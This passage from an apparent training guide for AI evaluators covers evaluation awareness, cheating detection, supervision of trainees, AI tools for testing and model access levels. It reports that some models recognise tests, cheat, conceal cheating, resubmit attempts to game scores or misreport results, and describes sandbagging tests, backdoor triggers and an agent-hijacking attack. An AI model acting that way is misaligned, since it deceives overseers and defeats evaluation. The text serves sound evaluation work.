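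METR also noted that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Trainees could test this by running the same ten tasks with and without a sentence that forbids looking for the answers.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can be harder to detect than cheating. An evaluator can read the transcript to see what a cheating model did, but a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may produce the same transcript as one that would always behave well.

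Apollo Research faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. In preliminary testing it found no serious misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. But the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo therefore believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. According to the summary in Anthropic's system card, which Apollo helped to write, readers should not treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

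The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model for three working days and did publish findings. The institute saw no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who only searched transcripts for words such as "test" would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

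Apollo and the institute saw very different rates of spoken awareness in the same model. They used different scenarios and may have tested different versions, so a rate measured in one test may not apply to another. The institute also compared Opus 4.6 with two earlier models on the same tasks, which made its findings useful even though awareness might have affected all three models. It warned that the model might behave differently if it had a real opportunity to sabotage research, or might do so too rarely for the test to detect.

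Evaluators with enough access can directly study how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In a test for sandbagging, Apollo gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasons to believe that a high score could block its release. The model still answered nearly every question correctly. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the samples that included such a reason, and in none of the comparison samples that didn't.

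Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Opus 4.6 that represents being tested. From this and related work, it estimated that the model's awareness of being tested modestly reduced bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests. Outside evaluators need access to the model's internal workings to repeat such an experiment.

A report can still draw some conclusions when a model may have recognised the test:

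| Observation | What the report may conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent honestly completes a hard task | It has the ability, with this setup | Whether it would use the ability unprompted |
| The agent fails the task | It did not show the ability | Whether it could have succeeded |
| The model behaves badly | It can behave this way under these conditions | How often it would do so in real use |
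| The model behaves well | It behaved well in these scenarios | Whether it would do so if it thought nobody was watching |

Successes on ability tests are the most reliable results, because a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one without cheating. Bad behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model might be playing along with a scenario it treats as fictional. The 3% limit from 100 clean trials also becomes less useful, because it may not hold outside the test.

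METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents of cheating and concealment by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer such incidents, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

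### Writing up the limits

The trainees run their 11 repaired tasks again. The agent passes seven, for a final score of 31 of 50, or 62%, with an interval of 48% to 74%. Their summary could read:

> The agent broke into 31 of 50 simulated small-business networks in at least three of five attempts, using common hacking tools and $50 of computing per target. The test does not establish whether it could break into more than half of such networks. We repaired 11 tasks after reading the transcripts and reran them. A larger budget might raise the score. We did not test attacks that involve deceiving staff, or networks that a professional was actively defending.

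This summary gives the setup before the score and is hard to mistake for a claim that the model is safe. OpenAI recommends that a full report state the claim, describe the tasks, and identify the exact model, tools, safeguards and budget. It should also explain how the evaluators got the model's best performance and how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination and sandbagging.

Trainees should also learn to report how independent the evaluator was, which that list omits. METR opened its account of GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the account. METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, so METR told readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

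### What to read

Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* and OpenAI's guidance suit different stages of training. Apollo's list contains dozens of papers and essays, sorted by subject and marked as core or optional, many with comments. It is a good introduction to how researchers think about agents, deception and the science of measurement. But its papers date from 2024 or earlier, and it still lists the original SWE-bench as a core benchmark. OpenAI's guidance is short, dates from May 2026 and mainly covers what to check and report. It does not explain how to test for misalignment, which several works on Apollo's list cover.

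Apollo and OpenAI seem to disagree about elicitation. Apollo advises most evaluators, especially individuals, to use the best public harness (the software around a model) and not spend much time improving it, because that can take a lot of time and developers probably have better versions anyway. OpenAI considers avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. A trainee can follow both by starting with the best public harness and changing it only when they find a specific problem in the transcripts. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in its own harness, Codex. This is reasonable, since many customers use Codex, but an independent evaluator should also try another harness in case a weakness doesn't show up in Codex.

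Trainees can start their first project after a little reading, then read other papers as questions come up. They could begin with the appendix of METR's 2023 paper on testing agents, Anthropic's account of the problems it met when building evaluations, OpenAI's guidance, and an essay by Jacob Steinhardt that is one of Apollo's core recommendations. Steinhardt argues for doing experiments in the order that yields the most information. For a first project, this means taking three tasks through all nine steps before writing the other 47.

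### When a trainee can lead a project

Before a trainee leads an evaluation, a supervisor should have seen them do each part of the work on a real project or a realistic exercise. Completing a course is not enough evidence that someone can lead one. A trainee who has not yet had to cut a project or disappoint a developer can lead the technical work while the supervisor makes those decisions.

- Write a claim that a specialist in the harm considers realistic, and say in advance which result would change a decision.
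- Find planted faults in someone else's tasks, including one that makes a task too easy.
- Improve an agent's score on spare tasks, and justify the decision to stop.
- Write scoring rules that lead a second person to the same verdict on at least 18 of 20 attempts.
- Correct a headline result after reading transcripts of both passes and failures.
- Calculate the right interval, and explain which uncertainties it leaves out.
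- Cut a four-week plan to two weeks without claiming more than the remaining tests support.
- Recognise when a question needs a biologist, security expert or statistician, and ask for help before running the test.
- Explain an unwelcome result, or a decision to give no assessment, to a colleague playing a developer who wants a better one.

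## Providing enough supervision

Few experienced evaluators have enough time to watch a trainee do every part of an evaluation. The most direct evidence of this shortage comes from 23 interviews that MATS conducted in late 2025.

### What employers told MATS

John Teichman of MATS conducted all the interviews. The interviewees came from AI developers, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and grant-makers. Most of the interviews were about technical work.

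They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls. Most organisations therefore hire people who can already work with little guidance. Some larger ones had enough senior staff to take on more people but faced internal limits on headcount.

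A bad hire wastes scarce supervision, so employers give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's recommendation, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. The shortage of supervisors therefore makes it harder for juniors both to learn the work and to earn the reference that gets them a job, since both require a senior researcher's time.

MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how many of the 23 interviewees reported a shortage. The interviews covered AI safety in general rather than evaluation. MATS also has a stake in the answer, because it runs fellowships that let employers observe candidates, and its report ends by inviting donations. Zurek's review reached a similar conclusion but relied heavily on MATS. Barnes's complaint that METR had money but could not hire enough researchers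 is better support, because it comes from an evaluator describing its own hiring.

The study's forecasts deserve more caution. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI takes over routine tasks. MATS had published an earlier study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues), based on 31 interviews in 2024. When a reader asked how well the earlier study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

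### Trials, longer placements and references

MATS made six recommendations based on the interviews. One is to give technical fellows practice in large, shared codebases, which would help anyone who will maintain a harness. Two others are to place governance fellows in real policy work and to teach fellows more about AI strategy. The remaining three are about how employers get to know candidates.

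Some organisations wanted to observe candidates for longer. A three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people but produce little research.

An evaluator could do both by giving 20 people a four-week trial with two hours of senior time a week, then offering the best five a six-month residency. The trials would take 160 senior hours and the residencies another 390, at the 78 hours each assumed earlier. Giving all 20 people a residency would take 1,560. The saving depends on four weeks being long enough to identify the right five, so the evaluator should use the trial to look for faults that show up early, such as ignoring evidence, and judge independence during the residency.

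The last recommendation is that mentors complete a standard assessment at the end of each placement, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references are of little use because every professor claims to have brilliant students. The assessment will have the same problem unless mentors also state how many people they have supervised and where this fellow ranks among them. An evaluator could add factual questions, such as whether the fellow found a broken task without help or withdrew a favourable result after reading the transcripts.

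### What supervisors do that courses cannot

Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions, size projects well and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS considers it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. A course can teach someone to calculate an interval because the answer can be checked immediately. It may take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking, and a fellow who works alone may never learn what the better question was.

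Suppose a fellow wants to measure how many facts about pathogens a model knows, because a public benchmark for this exists. The supervisor may know that every recent model scores near the maximum on it, so the result would not affect anyone's decision. A better project might test whether the model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory protocol.

Supervisors also catch invalid tasks. A beginner tends to start with the first file, but an experienced evaluator will probably start with the task that no model solved and the one that every model solved, because she has seen broken tasks of both kinds.

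Supervisors need similar judgement when results are surprising. If a small change to the harness raises the success rate from 20% to 70%, the change may have repaired a tool or exposed the answers to the model. The fellow may want to report the improvement, but a good supervisor first asks to read five of the new successes to see which happened.

Finally, supervisors decide when to abandon a task that isn't working. A fellow with ten days of model access may spend six of them repairing one simulated network because he has already spent a month building it. The supervisor, who did not build it, can more easily decide to drop it and use the remaining days for the tasks that work.

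Fellows can learn some of this judgement faster by making predictions. Before each weekly meeting, the fellow writes down which of three possible experiments to run next and what result they expect. The supervisor does the same separately, and they discuss the differences. A 12-week project gives them a dozen comparisons, and the results show whose predictions were better. The supervisor can also use the record as evidence for the final assessment.

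### A weekly plan and a division of labour

One senior researcher could supervise three fellows in six hours a week:

| Day | Activity | People | Senior time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Agree each project's main question and what result would end it | Senior researcher and fellows | 45 minutes |
| Tuesday | Fix problems with tools and computing | Engineer and fellows | None |
| Wednesday | Compare predictions and discuss decisions | Senior researcher with each fellow in turn | 2 hours 15 minutes |
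| Thursday | Read surprising transcripts together | Senior researcher, fellows and peer reviewer | 1 hour |
| Friday | Read written updates, new tasks and draft claims | Senior researcher | 2 hours |

This is only enough time if other people do the work that does not need the senior researcher:

| Role | Responsibilities | Hours a week for three fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | Choosing questions, judging surprising results, stopping work, approving claims | 6 |
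| Research manager | Timetable, contact with the developer, each fellow's progress | 4 |
| Engineer | Harness, computing, code review | 3 |
| Peer reviewer | Solving tasks, rescoring attempts, checking calculations | 3 |

A senior researcher who did all 16 hours alone would spend more than five hours on each fellow. With 12 hours a week, she could supervise two fellows alone or six with the full team. Six projects may be too many for one person to follow closely, so three or four is a safer target until the group sees how well the quality holds up.

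The peer reviewer must be able to block a task. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which studies how AI agents damage correct work when falsely accused of a mistake, used a strict version of this rule. Two people independently checked each batch of two tasks and recorded a verdict with evidence. A fresh AI session then repeated the checks, and any failure sent the batch back for revision.

The two people agreed on 93.2% of batches at first, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.64. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so they would have agreed on about 81% of batches by chance alone. Chance agreement is this high when both reviewers give one verdict to most batches. A group that wants to know whether its second reviewer adds anything can therefore learn more from the few tasks where the reviewers differ than from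 the overall percentage.

### How fast the supply of mentors can grow

Some fellows eventually become mentors, so training can relieve the shortage of supervisors as well as add to it. Suppose 20 mentors each take three fellows in each of two yearly cohorts. They train 120 people a year. If 60% of these stay in the field and one in ten of those who stay can later mentor, the field gains about seven mentors from each year's training. If two mentors leave each year, the net gain is about five:

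20 × 3 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 − 2 = 5.2

The first five numbers multiply together, so raising any one of them by 10% has the same effect. They differ in how wrong they could be. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Low case | Net gain | High case | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows per mentor: 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Share who stay: 60% | 40% | 2.8 | 80% | 7.6 |
| Share of those who can later mentor: 10% | 2% | −0.6 | 20% | 12.4 |
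| Mentors who leave each year: 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 1 | 6.2 |

Among those who stay, the share who can later mentor matters most, because it alone can turn growth into decline. If fewer than one in 36 become mentors, the supply shrinks. This share is also the hardest to estimate, because programmes count how many alumni get jobs rather than how many go on to supervise others.

If mentors take four fellows instead of three and give each less attention, the share who can later mentor might fall from 10% to 7.5%. The programme would then train 40 more fellows a year but produce no more mentors than before. If it reported only the number of people trained, it would show growth of a third.

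The calculation also leaves out the years it takes for former fellows to become able to supervise others. Suppose 10% of mentors leave each year. If fellows could supervise as soon as they finished, 20 mentors would become about 64 in five years. If they needed three more years, and there were no earlier cohorts to draw on, the number would fall below 15 before recovering to about 25. Training juniors is therefore a slow way to fix a shortage of supervisors, though it may be the only way that works at scale.

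Keeping existing mentors is much faster than training new ones. In this model, each fellow yields 0.06 of a mentor, so persuading one mentor to stay has the same effect as training 17 fellows. A group can also try to raise the share of fellows who become mentors, for example by letting second-year researchers supervise one fellow while a senior colleague checks their decisions. People who have already managed teams in other fields should need less practice.

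Three fellows per mentor may be optimistic. Longterm Wiki lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for MATS's summer 2026 round, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, the model's 20 mentors would train 48 people a year, and the net gain would be less than one mentor. But MATS mentors usually have another job, and some fellows may have several mentors, so full-time supervisors could probably take more fellows.

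### Using AI to write and run tests

If AI tools could do part of a mentor's work, each mentor could supervise more fellows. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for testing how models behave. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as a wealth manager asking for investment advice. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model needs. A second model, the judge, scores the conversation.

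Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. Petri saved a lot of engineering time, but the researchers already knew what the test should look like. Designing it the first time would have taken longer, even with Petri.

Anthropic warns that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios and that a person should set the goals. An auditor model can also spoil a good scenario. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, early versions of the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know, so those tests measured whether the model followed a hint. A fellow who read only the judge's scores would not have noticed the problem. Auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a collection of real chats, and such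 a recognisable style could help a model detect that it was being tested.

The choice of judge can also affect the ratings. When Anthropic compared five judges, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. An evaluator should therefore use judges from more than one developer and read a sample of transcripts before trusting any judge's ratings.

Independent evaluators may also hesitate to depend on a tool that belongs to a company they test. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, in May 2026. This gives evaluators a maintainer outside the company, although Anthropic made many of the original design choices.

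Petri helps researchers discover behaviour, while Bloom, another free tool from Anthropic, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios, runs them and scores the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to create tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. Designing and generating the tests took a few days.

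Gupta and colleagues also checked whether Bloom could tell ordinary models from models they had instructed to behave oddly. It separated nine of ten pairs. In the tenth, the odd behaviour was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. Bloom had therefore measured the pair correctly, but someone had to read the transcripts to find that out.

Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86 (95% interval roughly 0.75 to 0.92, given the sample size). This may overstate the agreement, because the judge was the best of 11 and the researchers had refined their instructions partly by studying its mistakes. The results also depended heavily on which model ran the conversations. Opus 4.1 raised scores for one odd behaviour, growing ever more cheerful, by about six points on a ten-point scale, compared with one point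 for GPT-5.

Neither tool would be much help to the trainees testing break-ins at a dental practice. Petri and Bloom simulate tools instead of running real ones, and Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or a task is complete. Tests of dangerous abilities still need working environments and someone who can tell whether an attack succeeded.

### Using AI to read transcripts

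AI can save a lot of reading. Transluce built Docent, a tool that searches agents' transcripts for broken tasks, harness faults and unexpected behaviour. On InterCode, a set of computer tasks, it found that agents were trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

According to Transluce, the newer Docent Agent investigates a whole collection of runs and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. The citations should save the supervisor time, because he or she can check five cited passages instead of reading 250 transcripts. They do not help the supervisor find problems that the tool missed.

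CAISI has used AI reviewers because it had too many transcripts for people to read. NIST explains that the reviewers score each transcript against a list of cheating methods known to be a risk on that benchmark. Someone has to write that list, and a new kind of cheating may not be on it.

Agreement between two AI reviewers can overstate their accuracy. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as judges. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. But on 25 cases with clear human and AI labels, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and matched the human label on 18 of the 23.

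People deliberately chose difficult cases to label, so 76% is not the judges' overall accuracy, but it does show that two models can make the same mistake. It makes sense for an evaluator to use a second AI judge to find cases where the judges disagree, which a person can then read. Reading a small random sample of the cases where they agree can also reveal errors they share.

### Agents as researchers

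AI agents can also try to do the whole project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

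The agents did all the engineering. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Both papers failed badly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours.

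The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Those reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. The agents had the criticism, time and money that a fellow would have wanted, but lacked the taste to use them. They added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

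The agents did better on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the coordinating agent, which had explicit instructions to check, caught all five cases where a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result. However, one agent saved an access token in its code repository, which could be a serious mistake for an evaluator with private access to a model.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced much the same failures, so a faulty harness is unlikely to explain them. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

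*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. The agents, also running on Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each agent could propose a method, train a model for about 30 minutes and see its score, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

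For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The agents were still cheaper to run. Each cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding compute for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

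Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem. But people had already chosen the behaviours, selected and validated the benchmarks, and written the rules, which is much of a supervisor's work in an evaluation group.

The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. A beginner might not recognise this as cheating, since rerunning an experiment is normally good practice.

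The two studies are consistent because they gave their agents different kinds of tasks. Chen's agents received a score after every attempt, so they could improve by trial and error. Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. Building a harness resembles Chen's tasks, because the harness either runs or fails, while deciding whether a test represents a real threat resembles Kirgis's.

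Mistakes in the second kind of work may also be harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then trust a model because of flawed research. An evaluation group that lets agents write the tasks, run them and judge the results takes a similar risk.

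### Whether AI saves senior time

Petri's 15 minutes and Chen's $4 an hour suggest that AI could free supervisors for other work. But the people MATS interviewed found senior engineers far more effective with AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. MATS concluded that automation may raise the skill people need, because checking AI's work requires more judgement than producing a first version.

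AI can save junior researchers time and still make a shortage of senior time worse. Suppose a fellow takes four hours to write a task and a senior researcher takes 30 minutes to check it. Fifty tasks then take 200 junior hours and 25 senior hours. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, the same 50 tasks take 50 junior hours but still 25 senior hours. If the fellow uses the saved time to write 200 tasks, checking them takes 100 senior hours, so a group already short of senior time would be worse off.

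The senior researcher could check a random 40 of the 200 instead, which takes 20 hours. If four are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the whole set is 4% to 23%, or roughly 8 to 46 faulty tasks. She would then know that the set needs more work, but not which of the other 160 tasks to repair. The best response is to send the whole set back to the fellow and a peer reviewer, then check a new sample.

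AI is most likely to save senior staff time when checking its work is much quicker than doing the work, for example when a tool cites the exact passage in which an agent cheated. It saves much less time on choosing the question or judging whether a task is realistic, because the supervisor has to think through the problem either way. A group can test this by recording senior hours per finished evaluation for a few months before and after it adopts a tool. Junior output is a worse measure because it could rise without the group finishing more evaluations.

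Heavy use of AI could also reduce the number of future mentors. Fellows probably develop judgement partly by writing bad tasks and finding out why they failed, so a fellow who delegates that work may finish more projects but learn less from each. No study here measured this effect. In the growth model, if the share of fellows who can later mentor fell from 10% to 5%, the net gain would drop from about five mentors a year to fewer than two. An easy precaution is to have each fellow write the first ten tasks and read the first 20 transcripts by hand, then run the AI tool on the same material and explain every difference.

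## Getting access to models, information and time

A group with trained staff still needs a model to test, information about how the developer built and tested it, and enough time to use both. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three separate kinds of access because a developer may offer a lot of one and little of another. Developers are unlikely to give a new group much access of any kind at first, so it should start with models it can test without an invitation.

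### Testing without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model through its public interface. Such tests show how the product behaves for ordinary customers and how well its safeguards work. They are less reliable for showing what the model could do without those safeguards, because refusals and filters can hide an ability. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits on ordinary accounts may leave an evaluator with too few runs for a reliable result. The tests also come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

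Testing a released product can still find serious problems. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI's early access had helped it understand how the system worked, so an outsider might have needed longer.

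Some public interfaces let customers do more than send prompts and read replies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have let customers adjust how a model chooses its next token, and Microsoft has let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, which means training it further on their own data. A group should check what is currently on sale before it asks a developer for special access.

A group can do much more with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers learned in training. The group can run the model on its own computers, train it to stop refusing requests and study its internal activity. The developer can't withdraw or change a downloaded copy, so other groups can repeat the test on the same model. The main obstacle is hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes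 each. Smaller models are good enough for learning the methods.

Even with an open model, the group will not usually know what was in the training data or what the developer's own tests found. Its results may also be weak evidence about the leading closed models. But a developer can use a published evaluation of an open model to judge the group when it asks for an invitation.

### Three levels of access

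Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information and control, and white-box access gives full access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues combine these types of model access with information and time to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
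|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, and a switch to turn filters off | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), subjects covered in training, how the safeguards work, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, the probability of each output token, and the filters' responses | Settings for tools and sampling, and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
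| AL3 | All internal activity, training with the evaluator's own objective, and direct access to the filters | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

The levels are an interpretation of the EU's Code of Practice, which provides for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. AL1 is meant to match best practice in the Code's terms, AL2 the state of the art, and AL3 more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others could read the Code differently, and that they knew only about access arrangements that were public.

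Many evaluations, including SecureBio's of Astra and the UK institute's of Claude Opus 4.6, have allowed far less time than even AL1 specifies. "Best practice" here refers more to the Code's standards than to developers' usual practice.

#### What AL1 allows

METR had about this level of access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and answers to METR's questions about key safety claims. An evaluator with this access can measure abilities, find obvious weaknesses and often tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

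Evaluators with AL1 access may miss behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by one particular eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so an evaluator who tries a million of them has a 1% chance of finding the backdoor.

A new group needs an invitation for AL1. Its best chance is probably a narrow assignment in a subject where the developer lacks expertise. Anthropic has created three tiers of outside evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A new group could also work as a subcontractor for an evaluator that already has access.

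#### What AL2 adds

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so a low score after fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. Access to token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. If a model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that answer once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can read the 0.1% from a single run. This works for short answers but not for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because no single probability describes the whole attempt.

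An AL2 evaluator could still miss a hidden behaviour that shows up only in the model's full internal activity. Fine-tuning may also fail to recover a suppressed ability if the evaluator has the wrong data or too little time.

Governments have had some of this access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores and details of their design. Charnock and colleagues think developers could safely offer AL2 today, but developers may not offer it to an unknown group. A new group can practise these methods on an open-weight model, or through a public fine-tuning service that does not screen out the data the group needs.

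#### What AL3 adds

At AL3, evaluators can look inside the model for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance, and alter its internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. They can also read the developer's internal test transcripts and check its reported results. Even at AL3, evaluators would miss a threat that nobody thought to test for, and they may misread what they find inside the model.

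In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire later that year appears to come close, since Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models. Open-weight models are the only realistic option for a new group, and they provide access to the model but not the information.

More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. An evaluator with three days has little use for 500 pages of internal reports. Token probabilities can partly compensate for limited time, but even a complete list of the training data would not reliably reveal a backdoor. When a developer offers a choice of access, evaluators should ask for whatever would remove the biggest doubt about their result.

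### Testing windows and rate limits

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often shared a single access point with other testers, and the developer limited how much they could use it. They quickly reached the limit and could not run large tests in the time available.

A group can work out in advance whether its test will fit. Suppose it has 100 tasks, runs each one five times, and uses 2 million tokens per run:

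100 × 5 × 2,000,000 = 1 billion tokens

The test takes about 17 hours at a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, and seven days of nonstop running at 100,000 tokens a minute. If four groups share the lower limit equally, each needs 28 days.

A window of five business days, from 9 a.m. Monday to 5 p.m. Friday, lasts 104 hours. At 100,000 tokens a minute, the group can complete 312 of its 500 runs. It should keep all 100 tasks and run each three times, because cutting tasks usually adds more uncertainty than cutting repetitions.

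This still leaves almost no time to fix mistakes. The trainees in the dental practice project had to repair and rerun 11 of their 50 tasks. Repeating the same share of this test would take another 37 hours at the lower limit. To finish its main runs in 48 hours and keep the rest of the week for reading transcripts and making repairs, the group needs about 350,000 tokens a minute reserved for it.

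The group should also ask how the developer counts tokens. An agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step, so most of its tokens may be repeated text. Some limits count this text in full and others do not, so the same test can take two days or a week.

But longer windows take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues also note that a model can change a lot in 20 business days, so the evaluator may test a version quite different from the one released. Developers can reduce this problem by providing versions as they train them. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

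### Why some evaluators want to work inside developers

Testing shortly before release can also be too late to prevent harm inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose earlier in development. Before such a test, a misaligned model might already have attacked other systems or tampered with its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, and an outsider who can only query the model cannot check those procedures.

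Embedded evaluators are supposed to see these things for themselves, but a few days on site may not be enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident initially had two days at OpenAI, and that two later visits brought the total to six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

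In their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer, researchers from METR and Redwood Research could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and provided devices that had to stay in the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

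The agreements that followed in October and November gave some evaluators better terms.

#### METR at Anthropic

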